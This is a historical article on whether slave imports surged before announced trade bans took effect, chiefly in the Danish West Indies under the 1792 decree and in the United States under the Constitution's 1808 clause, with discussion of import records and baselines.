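# Surges in slave imports before announced trade bans took effect

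## Banning the trade while keeping slavery: how a dated ban worked

From the sixteenth century to the 1860s, ships carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic to work on plantations and in mines and towns in the Americas. SlaveVoyages (2008), a public database of slaving voyages, estimates that 12.5 million people were embarked in Africa and that about 10.7 million of them reached land alive. Governments began to outlaw this trade in the 1790s. Several set a future date for the ban, and the trade stayed legal until then. In some places, traders and planters used the remaining time to bring in more captives than before.

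It is harder to establish how much of the rise in imports the deadlines caused than to show that imports rose. The question also matters outside the history of slavery, because governments still announce bans before they enforce them. They have done so for ivory and coal power, and they might one day do so for sentient AI, meaning AI systems that can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. People dispute whether any such systems exist.

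### Ending the trade and ending slavery

A ban on the slave trade stopped ships from landing new captives but freed nobody who was already in a colony. King Christian VII of Denmark-Norway signed the first such ban by a European state on 16 March 1792 and left slavery itself in place. EBSCO's *Denmark Abolishes the Slave Trade* notes that the governments that followed him did the same. The University of Idaho's *emancipation timeline* dates the end of slavery to 1838 in the British colonies and 1848 in the Danish and French ones. Danish planters therefore held people as property for 45 years after their import ban took effect in 1803, and British planters for about 30 years after Parliament's act of 1807. In the United States, the import ban took effect in 1808 and slavery ended in 1865.

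British abolitionists targeted the trade before slavery itself partly for tactical reasons. The London Abolition Committee, founded by twelve men in May 1787, debated within weeks whether to attack the trade, slavery or both. Some members wanted total emancipation, but the committee chose the trade as the more practical aim, according to the Understanding Slavery Initiative's *The Campaign for Abolition*. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate commerce, but its power over the colonies' internal affairs could be challenged. A trade ban also did not touch what planters regarded as their existing property, and the state had warships to enforce it.

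The committee also expected the ban to weaken slavery from within. Planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to work people less hard, spare pregnant women and help children survive, and each concession would bring the enslaved nearer to freedom. That argument assumed the supply would stop before planters could stock up.

### Why planters depended on imports

Among enslaved people in the sugar colonies, deaths exceeded births, the opposite of what demographers call natural increase, so only new captives kept the numbers up. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, put this yearly loss in Jamaica at 3.6 percent in the first quarter of the eighteenth century and 2.0 percent in the last. Over the century, Jamaican planters took in some 575,000 people, but the enslaved population grew by only about 250,000. In 1800, when roughly 300,000 people were enslaved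 there, a 2 percent loss meant planters had to buy about 6,000 people a year to keep the population constant.

Overwork, hunger, disease, accidents and brutal punishment all contributed. The historian Kenneth Morgan considers poor diet and the harsh routines of sugar cultivation the main causes. Planters had little financial reason to change, since by Sheridan's account raising a child born on the island generally cost more than buying an adult off a ship. They also preferred young men for field work. In 121 cargoes landed in Jamaica between 1764 and 1784, males outnumbered females by about nine to five, which further reduced births.

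North America was the main exception. Traders landed only about 427,000 Africans there over the whole trade, yet by 1865 the black population of the United States was more than ten times that. Sugar was a minor crop on the mainland, and the enslaved population grew by around a quarter every decade. An end to imports would at most make labour more expensive for a planter in Virginia, while a planter in Jamaica risked a shrinking workforce.

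The threat was real but smaller than the old death rates implied. After imports ended, Jamaica's enslaved population fell from 319,351 in 1807 to 309,167 in 1834, about 3 percent in 27 years. If the earlier decline of 2 percent a year had continued, it would have fallen by about two fifths. One likely reason for the difference is that the trade itself had kept the death rate high. To some extent, planters were importing people to replace recent arrivals who had died. Worthy Park, a large sugar estate, bought 144 people in 1792 and more the next year. Deaths rose at once, and almost a quarter of the newcomers died within three years.

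### The parts of a dated ban

A dated ban takes legal effect some time after a government adopts it or leads people to expect it. The time between is the grace period, during which the activity remains legal. The Danish decree had a grace period of almost eleven years. The United States act, which President Jefferson signed on 2 March 1807 and which took effect on 1 January 1808, had a formal grace period of ten months. But two decades earlier, the Constitution had set 1808 as the first year in which Congress could ban the trade, so a Charleston merchant could expect a ban well before the act passed. The announcement is often the hardest date to fix, because a vote in one chamber of a legislature, or even a bill that narrowly fails, can change what traders expect.

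The laws included grandfathering, which let slaveholders keep and use the people they had acquired before a ban took effect. Anyone landed before the deadline stayed legal property for life, and a woman's children inherited her condition. Captives landed after the deadline were contraband. A purchase made in time therefore held its value after the ban cut off the supply. There would have been little reason to hurry if the laws had instead freed everyone landed after the announcement.

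Those who favoured delay usually argued that planters needed time to make the enslaved population self-sustaining. In April 1797 the House of Commons asked the King to have colonial governors promote natural increase, so that the need for the trade would gradually disappear. Jamaica's slave code of 1788 already offered overseers twenty shillings for every child they raised to the age of twelve months, but Sheridan found little or no progress. While ships kept arriving and sugar paid well, buying people remained easier, and Jamaica imported more people in the 1790s than in any earlier decade.

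### How historians count the captives

The oldest import figures come from the yearly totals kept by colonial officers, who charged a duty on each captive landed. Sheridan treats the Jamaican totals as lower bounds, because smugglers landed people secretly to avoid the duty. The records can also contain clerical errors. For 1775, one official return lists 9,292 people landed in Jamaica and another lists 17,364. Edward Long, a planter who wrote a history of the island, suspected that the smaller figure covered only half the year, in which case a historian who relied on it would mistake a boom for a slump.

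Between 1702 and 1808 merchants landed 828,185 captives in Jamaica and shipped 193,597 of them on to other colonies, mostly foreign ones in the earlier decades. The captives who remained, known as retained imports, are a better measure than total landings of whether local planters were buying extra captives ahead of a ban. SlaveVoyages' *The Intra-American Slave Trade Database* (2018) describes a separate database of the onward traffic.

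Most historians now start from the SlaveVoyages database when they study the ocean crossing. Its editors compiled about 36,000 voyages from customs papers, newspapers, the shipping news in *Lloyd's List*, crew rolls, merchants' letters and court files on captured ships. They estimate that this gives at least some record of 85 percent of all voyages that took captives on board. Only about one voyage in six is known from a single historical record.

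Records of a slave voyage may count the people embarked in Africa or the people who disembarked at the other end. Across 6,430 voyages with usable records, an average of 12.1 percent of those embarked died on the way, ranging from 9.0 percent on ships from the Windward Coast to 19.5 percent on ships from south-east Africa. A colony's imports are the people landed, so comparing embarkations in one year with landings in another produces a false rise or fall.

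Sources often give only one of the two headcounts, at embarkation or at landing, and sometimes neither. The landing count survives for 18,346 voyages and the embarkation count for 8,285. SlaveVoyages' *The Slave Trade Database SPSS Codebook* (2019) therefore distinguishes data variables, which come from historical records, from imputed variables, which the editors calculate or infer and mostly label "IMP". Where one headcount is missing, the editors calculate it from the other using the average death rate for that part of Africa. Where both are missing, as for 12,789 voyages, they insert the average for ships of a similar type and period. With these additions, SlaveVoyages' *Variable List* has a landing total for 33,713 voyages.

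Imputing missing figures from averages is reasonable for long-run totals but risky for the last months before a deadline. For Danish ships, for example, a single average of 104.5 people landed per voyage, based on 34 voyages, covers 1794 to 1806. If captains packed their ships more tightly as the ban approached, the imputed figures would not show it. Where records are thin, the number of voyages is more reliable evidence than the number of people.

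### Reading one record

A small Danish voyage illustrates most of these points. SlaveVoyages lists the *Good Hope*, a vessel of 62 tons under a Captain Briscoe, as voyage 28027. Its main entries are these:

| Field | Entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Date voyage began | December 1802 | Recorded; the day is missing |
| Principal place of purchase (IMP) | Bight of Benin | A region of West Africa; no port named |
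| Date of arrival with captives | October 1803 | Recorded |
| First place of landing | St. Thomas | Recorded; an island in the Danish West Indies |
| Total embarked (IMP) | 81 | Estimated |
| Number arriving | 61 | Recorded |
| Outcome of voyage | Sold slaves in Americas, subsequent fate unknown | A standard code; the unknown fate is the ship's |

The editors inferred that 81 people embarked. As far as the entry shows, nobody recorded that number at the time, and the field for deaths is blank, so subtracting the 61 survivors from 81 does not establish that twenty people died at sea. The estimate is also rough. At the published average death rate for the Bight of Benin, 11.8 percent, 61 survivors would imply that about 69 people embarked, so the 81 apparently rests on some other ratio or an older version of the averages.

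The *Good Hope* set out in the last month before the Danish ban and landed its captives ten months after the ban began. The database's website lists voyages by year of arrival, which places this one after the deadline, but the downloadable version also includes the year of departure, which falls within the grace period. The entry does not record whether Danish officials treated the landing as lawful.

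### Surges and baselines

A surge is the amount by which imports exceed a baseline, which is the level expected if no ban had been announced. An anticipation surge is only the part of a rise during a grace period that happens because people expect the ban. Customs books can supply the import total, but historians have to construct the baseline because it describes a situation that never happened. The size of the surge they find depends heavily on how they construct the baseline.

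Whether Jamaica's slave imports surged in the 1790s depends on the baseline. Imports averaged about 14,400 people a year over the decade and peaked at 23,018 in 1793, the year after the House of Commons first voted to end the trade. In the 1780s the average was about 9,400 (the return for 1788 is missing). The increase of some 5,000 a year looks like planters buying ahead of abolition, but imports in the 1780s may have been unusually low, since war disrupted shipping and hurricanes struck the island in five of those years. Compared with the average of about 16,000 a year from 1773 to 1776, the 1790s average shows no increase, but those were boom years, so that baseline is skewed too.

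Higher sugar and coffee prices are another obvious explanation for the imports. In 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, revolted. The colony had produced as much as all the British Caribbean colonies together, and its collapse raised prices. Coffee more than doubled in London within five years, and raw sugar rose by about a fifth. Jamaican planters therefore had reason to buy more enslaved workers whatever Parliament did, and Sheridan attributes the decade's imports mainly to these profits. Some planters may also have been thinking of abolition, but the import totals alone are not enough to separate the two motives.

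A jump of this size could also happen without any threat of a ban. Jamaican imports nearly doubled between 1773 and 1774, from 9,676 to 18,448, even though the island's legislature raised the duty on each captive from ten shillings to fifty that year. A credit crisis elsewhere had diverted slave ships from the Windward Islands and the mainland colonies to Jamaica.

Historians can just as easily miss the effect of an approaching ban. War, tight credit or a shortage of ships can prevent a surge in imports during the grace period, even when planters are desperate to buy. To separate the ban's effect from these other influences, historians need evidence beyond import totals, such as prices, the months in which ships sailed, or imports into a neighbouring colony that faced the same markets but no deadline.

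## Denmark-Norway: a ban decreed in 1792 for 1803

Denmark-Norway's Caribbean colony, the Danish West Indies, consisted of three small islands. St. Thomas and St. John were too hilly for sugar cane, so planters concentrated on the flatter St. Croix. *Unsettling the Slave Master* (Rönnbäck et al., 2025) describes St. Croix as a plantation economy based almost entirely on cash crops for export, chiefly sugar. Danish traders bought captives at forts on the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, and carried only about 1 percent of all the captives shipped across the Atlantic.

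The Danish government wanted slave imports to rise before the ban took effect, and it lent planters money to buy captives. The rise that followed is easy to document, but the loans make it hard to attribute to the deadline alone.

### A slave owner's proposal

Danes argued little about the slave trade before 1791. In 1760 the bishop of Copenhagen, Erik Pontoppidan, defended it, arguing that Africans were no worse off materially in the West Indies than at home and could become Christians there. The most important Danish attack came in 1788 from Paul Erdmann Isert, a physician who had worked on the Gold Coast. He had crossed to St. Croix on the slave ship *Christiansborg* with 452 captives, who rose against the crew. The sailors put down the revolt, and 34 Africans died. Isert proposed growing sugar in Africa so that nobody would have to make the crossing.

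His idea came to nothing, and what debate there was drew mostly on the much louder one in England, according to the Danish National Archives' *Timeline on the Danish slave trade*. Danish reformers opposed only the ocean trade. They accepted slavery as necessary to the plantations and did not challenge the buying and selling of people within the islands.

Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister and one of three men who had effectively ruled the kingdom since a coup in 1784, turned this into policy. According to the archivist Erik Gøbel's *Danmarks slavehandelsforbud 1792* (2009), he ran a family business that included a sugar refinery in Copenhagen, a gun factory, a dozen or so ships and four West Indian plantations, where more than a thousand enslaved people produced 350 tons of sugar and 175,000 litres of rum a year. The plantations provided by far the largest part of his income. The historian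 Philip D. Morgan's *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010) adds that Schimmelmann was the largest slave owner in the colony and a prominent shareholder in the Danish slave-trading company.

In the early summer of 1791, a few weeks after the British Parliament had rejected an abolition bill, Schimmelmann privately sounded out the head of the government, A. P. Bernstorff, and the official in charge of the customs chamber, which administered the islands. By June they had an informal agreement. On 16 July he had his secretary write out a twenty-page memorandum for a commission that did not yet exist.

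The King appointed the commission on 5 August 1791 "for the better regulation" of the slave trade. Its members were Schimmelmann and six senior officials, including the private secretary, Ernst Philip Kirstein, who also became the commission's secretary. It had no formal terms of reference. The commissioners signed their report on 28 December. It ran to 102 large pages with eight appendices, mostly of figures on the trade and the enslaved population. Gøbel finds that the report's main ideas were already in Schimmelmann's memorandum.

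### The plan to replace imports with births

The commissioners thought the islands could eventually do without the slave trade, but they asked for ten years of free import first, to enlarge the enslaved population and correct its balance of sexes and ages. During those years, the state would help owners buy more workers and try to convince them that treating enslaved people better was in their own interest. The commissioners believed that once births matched deaths, the trade could stop without harming the plantations.

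The sex ratio mattered because the number of births depends on the number of women. Danish ships of the period carried an average of 349 captives, of whom 56 percent were men and 10 percent boys. Only about a third were women and girls, so a workforce drawn from these ships would struggle to replace itself even under good conditions. Planters also needed women young enough to have children, and enough working adults to keep the estates going until those children grew up.

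Ten years was a short time for this. A girl born in 1793 would be nine years old when the ban began, so for most of the following decade the field gangs would still consist largely of adults planters had bought before then. Buying more people before the ban was therefore part of the plan. The preamble of the decree that followed made the end of purchases depend on first supplying the plantations with enough people.

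The British abolitionists expected scarcity to force planters to treat enslaved people better, whereas the Danish commissioners wanted treatment to improve first, while new captives were plentiful and the state was helping to pay for them. This order weakened the Danish plan, because a planter who worked people to death in 1795 could replace them on credit. He would bear the full cost only after 1803, and only if the government then upheld the ban.

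The commissioners also tried to show that Denmark could afford to give up the trade. They described its contribution to Danish commerce and shipping as very modest, and estimated that about 16 percent of the captives on Danish ships in the 1780s had died during the crossing, or some 56 people in an average cargo. Finally, they appealed to the King's reputation, saying that a Danish ban would impress the other slave-trading nations and might be a blessing to whole peoples.

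### What the decree allowed and forbade

Christian VII signed the decree, which had a short preamble and six brief clauses, on 16 March 1792. From 1 January 1803, it banned his subjects from all slave trading outside the Danish West Indies, including transport across the Atlantic and exports from the Danish forts in Africa. Planters could still sell people to one another within the colony.

Until 1803, the decree made importing captives easier than before. Ships of every nation could bring them to the islands. For each person landed, the importer gained the right to export a certain quantity of sugar, on more favourable terms if the captive was a woman. Raw sugar from the islands normally went to refineries in Denmark, so this right gave foreign captains a valuable return cargo. According to Einarsson (2026), in *Imperial Reform and the 1792 Abolition of the Danish Slave Trade*, the government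 also opened the slave trade, which monopolies had controlled, to all Danish nationals and offered subsidies to get as many Africans as possible to the colonies before the supply ended.

One clause, which took effect immediately, banned the export of enslaved people from the colony so that planters could not import them on these terms and resell them abroad. Resale was an obvious risk because traders had been selling a large share of Danish cargoes to foreign islands, especially French ones.

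The state also lent planters money on favourable terms to buy captives. It had already taken over a series of large loans that plantation owners had raised in the Netherlands, and from 1787 indebted estates had to send it regular reports on their management, according to the Danish National Archives' *Sources on slavery in the Danish West Indies*. Lending for captives increased the treasury's stake in these estates. The government also gave tax relief on imported women. Officials even considered "breeding plantations", where enslaved women would raise the next generation of workers, according to the National Museum of Denmark's *The Danish Colony in the West Indies*.

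Planters thus had two reasons to buy captives during the grace period. They expected the supply to end, and the state was temporarily making captives easier to obtain. Strictly, only purchases made for the first reason belong to an anticipation surge. But the second reason also depended on the ban, since the government offered this help to prepare the colony for it. The effect of the loans is therefore part of the whole Danish policy's effect on imports. It would have to be subtracted to estimate the effect of the announcement alone, and no Danish figures exist for a colony that received the announcement without the loans.

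### Why Copenhagen acted

The decree contains no moral argument against the trade and no claim that Denmark was the first to act. Historians have had to look elsewhere for the motives, and they disagree about which came first.

Schimmelmann is the best evidence for a humanitarian motive. Gøbel credits him with a basic humanitarian conviction and stresses that he started the process in spite of his own economic interests. This is fair but incomplete. Schimmelmann had over a thousand enslaved workers and reason to fear the loss of supply, but he also stood to benefit from a scheme that helped planters acquire more enslaved workers before the ban took effect.

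According to the strategic explanation, ministers in Copenhagen expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then press smaller nations to follow. Morgan calls the Danish move a "preemptive strike", intended to avoid a clash at sea with the major powers. Abolition would also cost Denmark little, because the trade mattered little to its economy and the African forts were expensive to maintain. By acting early, Denmark could choose its own date and prepare the islands. Pernille Røge's *Why the Danes Got There First* (2014) likewise treats the decision as trans-imperial, with causes partly outside Denmark.

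If ministers already expected a British ban to disrupt the supply of captives, planters may have expected it too, and some might have bought more people in the 1790s even without a Danish decree.

The National Museum of Denmark argues that the ban was ultimately about money, since deaths on the crossing cost the traders heavily. These losses help explain why Danish merchants did so little to defend the trade, but not why the state then encouraged ten more years of voyages.

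Einarsson accepts parts of the humanitarian and strategic accounts but thinks historians have focused too narrowly on the commission. In the same years, the government dismantled trade monopolies in Iceland and Finnmark (northern Norway), debated ending the one in Greenland, and carried out extensive farm reforms at home. He sees the slave trade decree as another product of a new economic outlook that favoured free trade and free labour. Opening the slave trade to all comers fits the free-trade part of this explanation well. The free-labour part is harder to reconcile with a policy that kept slavery in place and lent planters money to extend it, although the commissioners plainly believed that a settled, locally born workforce would serve the islands better than a bought one.

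The delay is easiest to explain if ministers wanted to keep the sugar colony productive. A government concerned only with the suffering on slave ships would have had little reason to encourage more voyages. But Schimmelmann needed a measure his colleagues would accept, so a compromise on timing does not show that his convictions were insincere.

### How far the trade grew

Gøbel counts about 350 voyages on the triangular route from Denmark to Africa, the West Indies and back between the 1660s and 1802. Together they carried around 100,000 Africans. During the phase-out from 1793 to 1802 the yearly average was 13 ships with 2,500 captives on board, by far the highest in the history of the Danish trade. Subtracting that decade from his totals gives a rough comparison with everything that came before:

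| | 1660s to 1792 | 1793 to 1802 |
|---|---|---|
| Voyages | about 220 | about 130 |
| Voyages a year | fewer than 2 | 13 |
| Captives carried | about 75,000 | about 25,000 |
| Captives a year | fewer than 600 | 2,500 |
| Captives per voyage | about 340 | about 190 |

A quarter of all the people these ships carried crossed in the last ten legal years. However, comparing those years with the long-run average exaggerates the jump, because the average includes the trade's small beginnings in the seventeenth century. The 1780s, the last full decade before the decree, would be a better baseline, but these totals do not separate them from earlier decades.

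The number of voyages grew much faster than the number of captives. Unexpectedly, the last line of the table shows that the average ship of the final decade carried little more than half as many people as its predecessors. The growth therefore came from more ships rather than, on average, more people aboard each one. A likely reason is that the end of the monopoly let in smaller merchants with smaller vessels.

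Even so, 190 people per ship is well above the 104.5 that the SlaveVoyages editors assume a Danish voyage landed when there is no headcount. Deaths at sea explain only part of the gap. The editors' average may rest more heavily on small vessels like the *Good Hope*, in which case it would understate how many people the larger ships from Copenhagen carried.

Black Women in Europe's *The Danish Norwegian Slave Ship Fredensborg*, which reproduces text from a UNESCO project, gives a higher total for the decade. It says some 30,000 Africans were exported during the last ten years of legal trade, against the 25,000 that follow from Gøbel's yearly average. The two numbers probably cover different things. Gøbel counts only voyages that began in Denmark, while a count of all exports could include the unknown number of ships that he says sailed directly between the West Indies and Africa. The totals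 for the whole history of the Danish trade differ in the same proportion, with about 100,000 people on Gøbel's triangular voyages and around 120,000 on all Danish ships by the National Museum's estimate. The direct voyages could explain both differences, though the matching proportions may be a coincidence.

Both totals count people taken from Africa by ship, not those who stayed in the Danish islands. Some captives died at sea, and captains could sell others in foreign colonies without landing them on Danish soil. Foreign ships also brought captives to the islands, and counts of Danish voyages don't include them.

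Import totals can be checked against the size of the enslaved population, which rose from 28,000 in 1791 to 36,000 in 1803 even though deaths continued to exceed births. Imports therefore had to account for all 8,000 additional people and also replace the yearly loss. If deaths exceeded births by 2 percent of the population a year, as in Jamaica at the time, imports must have totaled about 16,000 people over the twelve years. At 4 percent, the total would have been about 23,000.

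If 16 percent of captives still died on the way, Gøbel's figures imply that ships from Denmark landed some 21,000 people between 1793 and 1802. At the lower loss rate, at least 5,000 of them must have ended up in foreign colonies, and more if foreign ships were also supplying the islands. At the higher rate, the Danish planters could have absorbed all of them and needed more. These estimates are rough and leave out the imports of 1792, but they establish that planters kept a large number of the captives, so the rise in Danish shipping was more than a boom in resale to the French and Spanish islands.

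### Sugar, work and death on St. Croix

The population grew, as the commissioners had asked, but the rest of their plan failed. Gøbel concludes that planters evidently found it more profitable to import people than to improve conditions for those they already held, which might have raised fertility and life expectancy.

*The Paradox of Abolition* (2024), by Rasmus Christensen, Justin Roberts and Philip D. Morgan, examines sugar production and the demography of enslaved people on St. Croix, the main sugar island, from 1792 to 1804. In the Same Sea, the University of Copenhagen project where Christensen worked, summarises the findings in *New Publication* (2024), and they run against the commission's hopes. Planters used the grace period to increase slave imports massively. They also imposed harsher work routines, and mortality rose in both the short and the long term.

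Part of the explanation is that planters switched some of their land to a variety of cane named Otaheite, after the old name for Tahiti. It took more work than the older cane but would grow on poorer ground, so estates could plant fields that had not been worth cultivating before. The additional workers did not reduce the work for those already there, because planters extended the fields to match.

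New arrivals died at high rates, as at Worthy Park in Jamaica, and that alone could have raised the number of deaths on St. Croix during the 1790s. But that effect should have faded within a few years of the last arrivals. The essay's finding that mortality was also higher in the long run suggests a more lasting cause. The expansion of sugar onto marginal land is a good candidate, because the fields and labour routines would have remained after the ban took effect.

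This is perhaps the most important Danish result for grace periods in general. During the ten years, planters not only bought captives earlier than they otherwise would have, but also invested in a larger and more demanding sugar industry, which enslaved people had to sustain after the imports stopped. That expansion was part of the reason planters later complained that they could not manage without new captives.

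### The planters' bet

According to Gøbel, West Indian planters were betting that the government would not enforce the ban. This is a good explanation for their failure to improve conditions for enslaved people, because planters who expected to keep buying workers had little reason to adopt a policy of raising them from birth.

Disbelief in the ban explains the rush to import less well. A planter who was sure that the trade would continue had no need to buy early, and would have bought more people in the 1790s only because credit was easy and supply plentiful. The colony as a whole probably hedged, since planters could doubt the ban and still borrow while loans were on offer. Extra workers would be useful either way, and worth more if the ban held. But to the extent that planters disbelieved the deadline, the state's help must have driven imports more than fear of the ban did.

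Plantation owners appealed to Copenhagen several times for a postponement, but the government refused, and the ban took effect on 1 January 1803. Many owners still maintained that they could not keep up the number of enslaved people without imports, and in 1804 officials carried out a survey to find out whether the transition needed more time. They asked every plantation on the three islands for the sex, age, marital status, birthplace and occupation of its enslaved people, and for the number of houses and the land set aside for growing food. This information could help show whether births could replace imports. According to the Danish National Archives, the government did not extend the transition period.

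Planters could therefore go on hoping for more than a year after the deadline. That may help to explain why the price of enslaved workers did not rise in the short term after the trade closed, even though the supply from Africa had been cut off. Lasse Bendtsen, a curator at the National Museum of Denmark, reported this finding in a 2016 article about slave sales on St. Croix. He took the prices from the auction books of the town of Christiansted from 1764 to 1848. To compare like with like, he included only adults sold individually in the local currency, 5,391 people in all. In the long run, the closure helped to shrink the market.

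Prices may have stayed flat because planters had already bought as many enslaved people as they needed. Buyers may also have seen the ban coming. An enslaved adult could be expected to work for years, so anyone who believed in the deadline would have paid more in the late 1790s, and prices need not have jumped when it arrived. A third possibility is that planters expected the government to give way after the survey. The auction prices are evidence against a severe and immediate labour shortage, which was the planters' main argument for delay. However, the sample averages only about 63 people a year, so a modest rise in any single year could easily escape notice.

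Captives also continued to arrive in the colony's harbours. St. Thomas was a free transit port, where foreign ships could legally stop on their way from Africa to other nations' colonies. Danish officials recorded about 2,000 captives a year in transit from 1803 to 1807, almost as many as Danish ships had carried annually before the ban. The *Good Hope*, which reached St. Thomas ten months after the ban began, may have been part of this traffic. Bendtsen notes that an earlier export ban had also left transit trading legal; it was aimed chiefly at British planters, who might otherwise have moved their workers to islands that France ceded in 1763.

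Some Danish ships traded illegally after 1803, but nobody knows how many, because their captains had good reason to leave no record. Danish sailors could also evade the ban by joining foreign slave ships, including Spanish ones. British forces occupied the Danish West Indies in December 1807 and ended all imports and exports of captives there, including the transit trade. The slave trade continued nearly unhindered on the Gold Coast into the 1820s, and local Danish officials took part in it. The trade was almost the only reason for the Danish presence there.

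## The United States Constitution: no federal ban before 1808

Article I, Section 9 of the United States Constitution, drafted in Philadelphia in 1787, barred Congress until 1808 from prohibiting the "Migration or Importation of such Persons" as the existing states chose to admit. Unlike the Danish decree, it did not set a date for the slave trade to end. The drafters avoided the word "slave", but Lloyd and Martinez note in *The Slave Trade Clause* that people at the time took the phrase to mean chiefly enslaved Africans. In the meantime, Congress could tax these imports at up to ten dollars a person.

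The clause restrained only Congress, so any state could close or reopen its own ports to the trade whenever it liked. It also covered only the states "now existing", so Congress could keep captives out of the western territories at once. From 1808 Congress could ban imports everywhere, but it did not have to, and without a federal ban the trade would stay legal wherever a state allowed it.

The Constitution ruled out a federal ban before 1808 but did not schedule one for that year. A planter in 1788 knew how long imports were safe from federal prohibition but had to guess what Congress would do afterwards.

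### The bargain of August 1787

The Convention's first full draft, which John Rutledge of South Carolina delivered on 6 August, barred Congress from ever prohibiting or taxing the importation of slaves. CSAC's *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025) reproduces the debates that turned this permanent protection into a temporary one. Rufus King of Massachusetts complained on 8 August that he had hoped for at least a time limit. On 21 August Luther Martin of Maryland proposed letting Congress prohibit or tax the trade. He pointed out that five slaves would count as three free people in allocating seats in the House of Representatives, so a state could gain seats by importing slaves.

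Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia replied that their states would stay out of the Union. Rutledge said religion and humanity had nothing to do with the matter, and that the real question was whether the southern states would join. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney said South Carolina's voters would reject the Constitution even if he and all his colleagues signed it and campaigned for it.

Some of the same men suggested that their states would probably give up the trade if left alone. James Wilson of Pennsylvania replied that states planning to stop importing slaves soon would never refuse to unite merely because Congress might make them stop. General Pinckney then conceded that he did not expect South Carolina to stop "in any short time". John Dickinson of Delaware did not believe the southern states would carry out their threat to stay out of the union, but most delegates preferred not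 to test it. Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who called the trade iniquitous, thought it better to let the imports continue than to lose the southern states.

Opponents of the trade also had interests at stake. General Pinckney observed that Virginia had more slaves than it wanted and that a ban would raise their value. George Mason of Virginia condemned the trade as "infernal" and warned that western settlers were already calling for slaves and would get them through South Carolina and Georgia, whatever Virginia did.

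The Convention sent the dispute to a committee, along with a proposal to require a two-thirds majority in Congress for laws on shipping. Southern planters wanted that requirement because they feared New England would use such laws to drive up freight costs. Martin, who sat on the committee, later wrote that the New Englanders were willing to allow the slave trade for a limited time if the southerners dropped the two-thirds rule. W. E. B. Du Bois quotes his letter in *The Suppression of the African Slave-Trade to the United States of America* (1896). On 24 August the committee reported a clause that protected slave imports until 1800.

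General Pinckney moved the next day to change 1800 to 1808, and Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts seconded him. The notes record no argument for the extra eight years. James Madison of Virginia objected that twenty years would "produce all the mischief that can be apprehended" from the freedom to import slaves, and that so long a term would dishonour the nation more than leaving the subject out of the Constitution. The motion passed by seven states to four. New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut joined Maryland, the Carolinas and Georgia in favour, while New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia voted against. If two of the New England states had opposed the motion, the date would have stayed at 1800. Du Bois suspects a further bargain, since the majority formed without further debate.

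Madison's objection comes from his own notes, and he may not have written that part in 1787. According to *25 August* (Hazzard, 2019), the scholar Mary Bilder thinks the paper and text suggest he wrote it in late 1789. By then Madison had spoken in Congress for taxing slave imports, so he had some reason to want his earlier opposition on record. Virginia's vote against the extension is at least consistent with what he wrote.

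In September Rutledge also secured a provision in Article V, which governs amendments, barring any change to the clause before 1808. Opponents of the trade could not bring the date forward even if almost every state agreed.

### What people expected to happen in 1808

The Constitution needed the approval of nine states, and its supporters described the 1808 date differently in different places. Wilson told Pennsylvania's convention that the clause laid "the foundation for banishing slavery out of this country". In *Federalist, no. 42*, a newspaper essay of January 1788, Madison called it "a great point gained in favor of humanity" that the trade might end forever after twenty years, a much warmer verdict than the one in his notes. In a pamphlet reprinted in The Founders' Constitution's *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 1*, the Philadelphia merchant Tench Coxe argued that a temporary exception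 amounts to an admission that the practice should end.

South Carolinians heard nearly the opposite. Robert Barnwell predicted that northern shipowners would never cut off the crops that filled their ships, so the trade would "continue forever" unless the southern states stopped it themselves. David Ramsay also thought a ban improbable, but he told voters that planters need not fear one. He said the imports of the next twenty years, added to natural increase and to slaves from states further north, would supply enough workers for all the land in South Carolina.

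The clause's opponents disagreed just as sharply. Rawlins Lowndes of South Carolina complained that the North was determined "soon to tie up our hands". In New Hampshire, Joshua Atherton objected that the trade was not guaranteed to end even in 1808. Mason called the clause "a fatal section", according to *Debate in Virginia Ratifying Convention* in The Founders' Constitution.

Abolitionists disliked the delay, but many supported ratification. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, Congress had no power over commerce and no prospect of ever banning the trade. *Abolitionists, Congress, and the Atlantic Slave Trade* (Wood 2022) recounts that James Pemberton, a leading Philadelphia Quaker, expected the states to abolish the trade separately "in much less time", with the federal power in reserve. For about fifteen years, Pemberton's forecast looked more accurate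 than Ramsay's.

### The states close their ports

Several states had acted before the Convention met. Kenneth Morgan (2025), in *The Slave Trade and Revolutionary North America, 1774–1787*, lists bans in Delaware in 1776, Vermont in 1777, Virginia in 1778, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts in 1780 and New Hampshire in 1783. Maryland had one as well. By 1787 the trade was an open question only in the far South, and the number of states that permitted it kept falling:

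| Period | States that allowed imports from Africa |
|---|---|
| 1783 to 1787 | South Carolina, Georgia and, with a heavy duty, North Carolina |
| 1787 to 1794 | Georgia and North Carolina |
| 1794 to 1798 | Georgia |
| October 1798 to December 1803 | None |

South Carolina had reopened Charleston to slave ships in 1783, after the war with Britain, and the ships landed thousands of people over the next four years. Planters bought many of them on credit they could not repay. The state suspended imports in 1787, and General Pinckney seems to have had this in mind when he told the Convention that South Carolina stopped slave imports "occasionally as she now does". Its delegates were threatening to leave the Union over a right their state was not using. In 1788 the legislature voted a five-year ban to keep planters in the newer inland districts from deepening the debt crisis, according to Cabot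 in *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?*.

By the time that ban was due to expire, the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue had rebelled. Thousands of refugees were reaching American ports, some bringing slaves whom officials suspected of spreading revolt. South Carolina's legislature declared further imports "inexpedient" in 1792 and kept renewing the ban until 1803. North Carolina, which had dropped its heavy duty in 1790, prohibited imports in 1794.

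Georgia was then the only legal market left, and Cabot describes a brisk trade there from 1795 to 1798. A convention completed the *Georgia Constitution of 1798* on 30 May, and it prohibited imports from Africa or any other foreign place "after the first day of October next", as quoted in Seth Kaller's *Georgia Constitution of 1798 Prohibits Both the Importation of Slaves and Emancipation*. Four months was too short for a merchant to send out a new ship in response; the Danish *Good Hope* had needed ten months. At most, captains already at sea could have hurried or changed course for Savannah.

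The notice may have been much longer than that. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Slavery in Antebellum Georgia* reports that the legislature passed a ban in 1793 that took effect only in 1798, which would put the whole busy period within the five years' notice. But Du Bois could not find the text of the 1793 law and thought it was aimed at free black people, though it might have covered slaves too.

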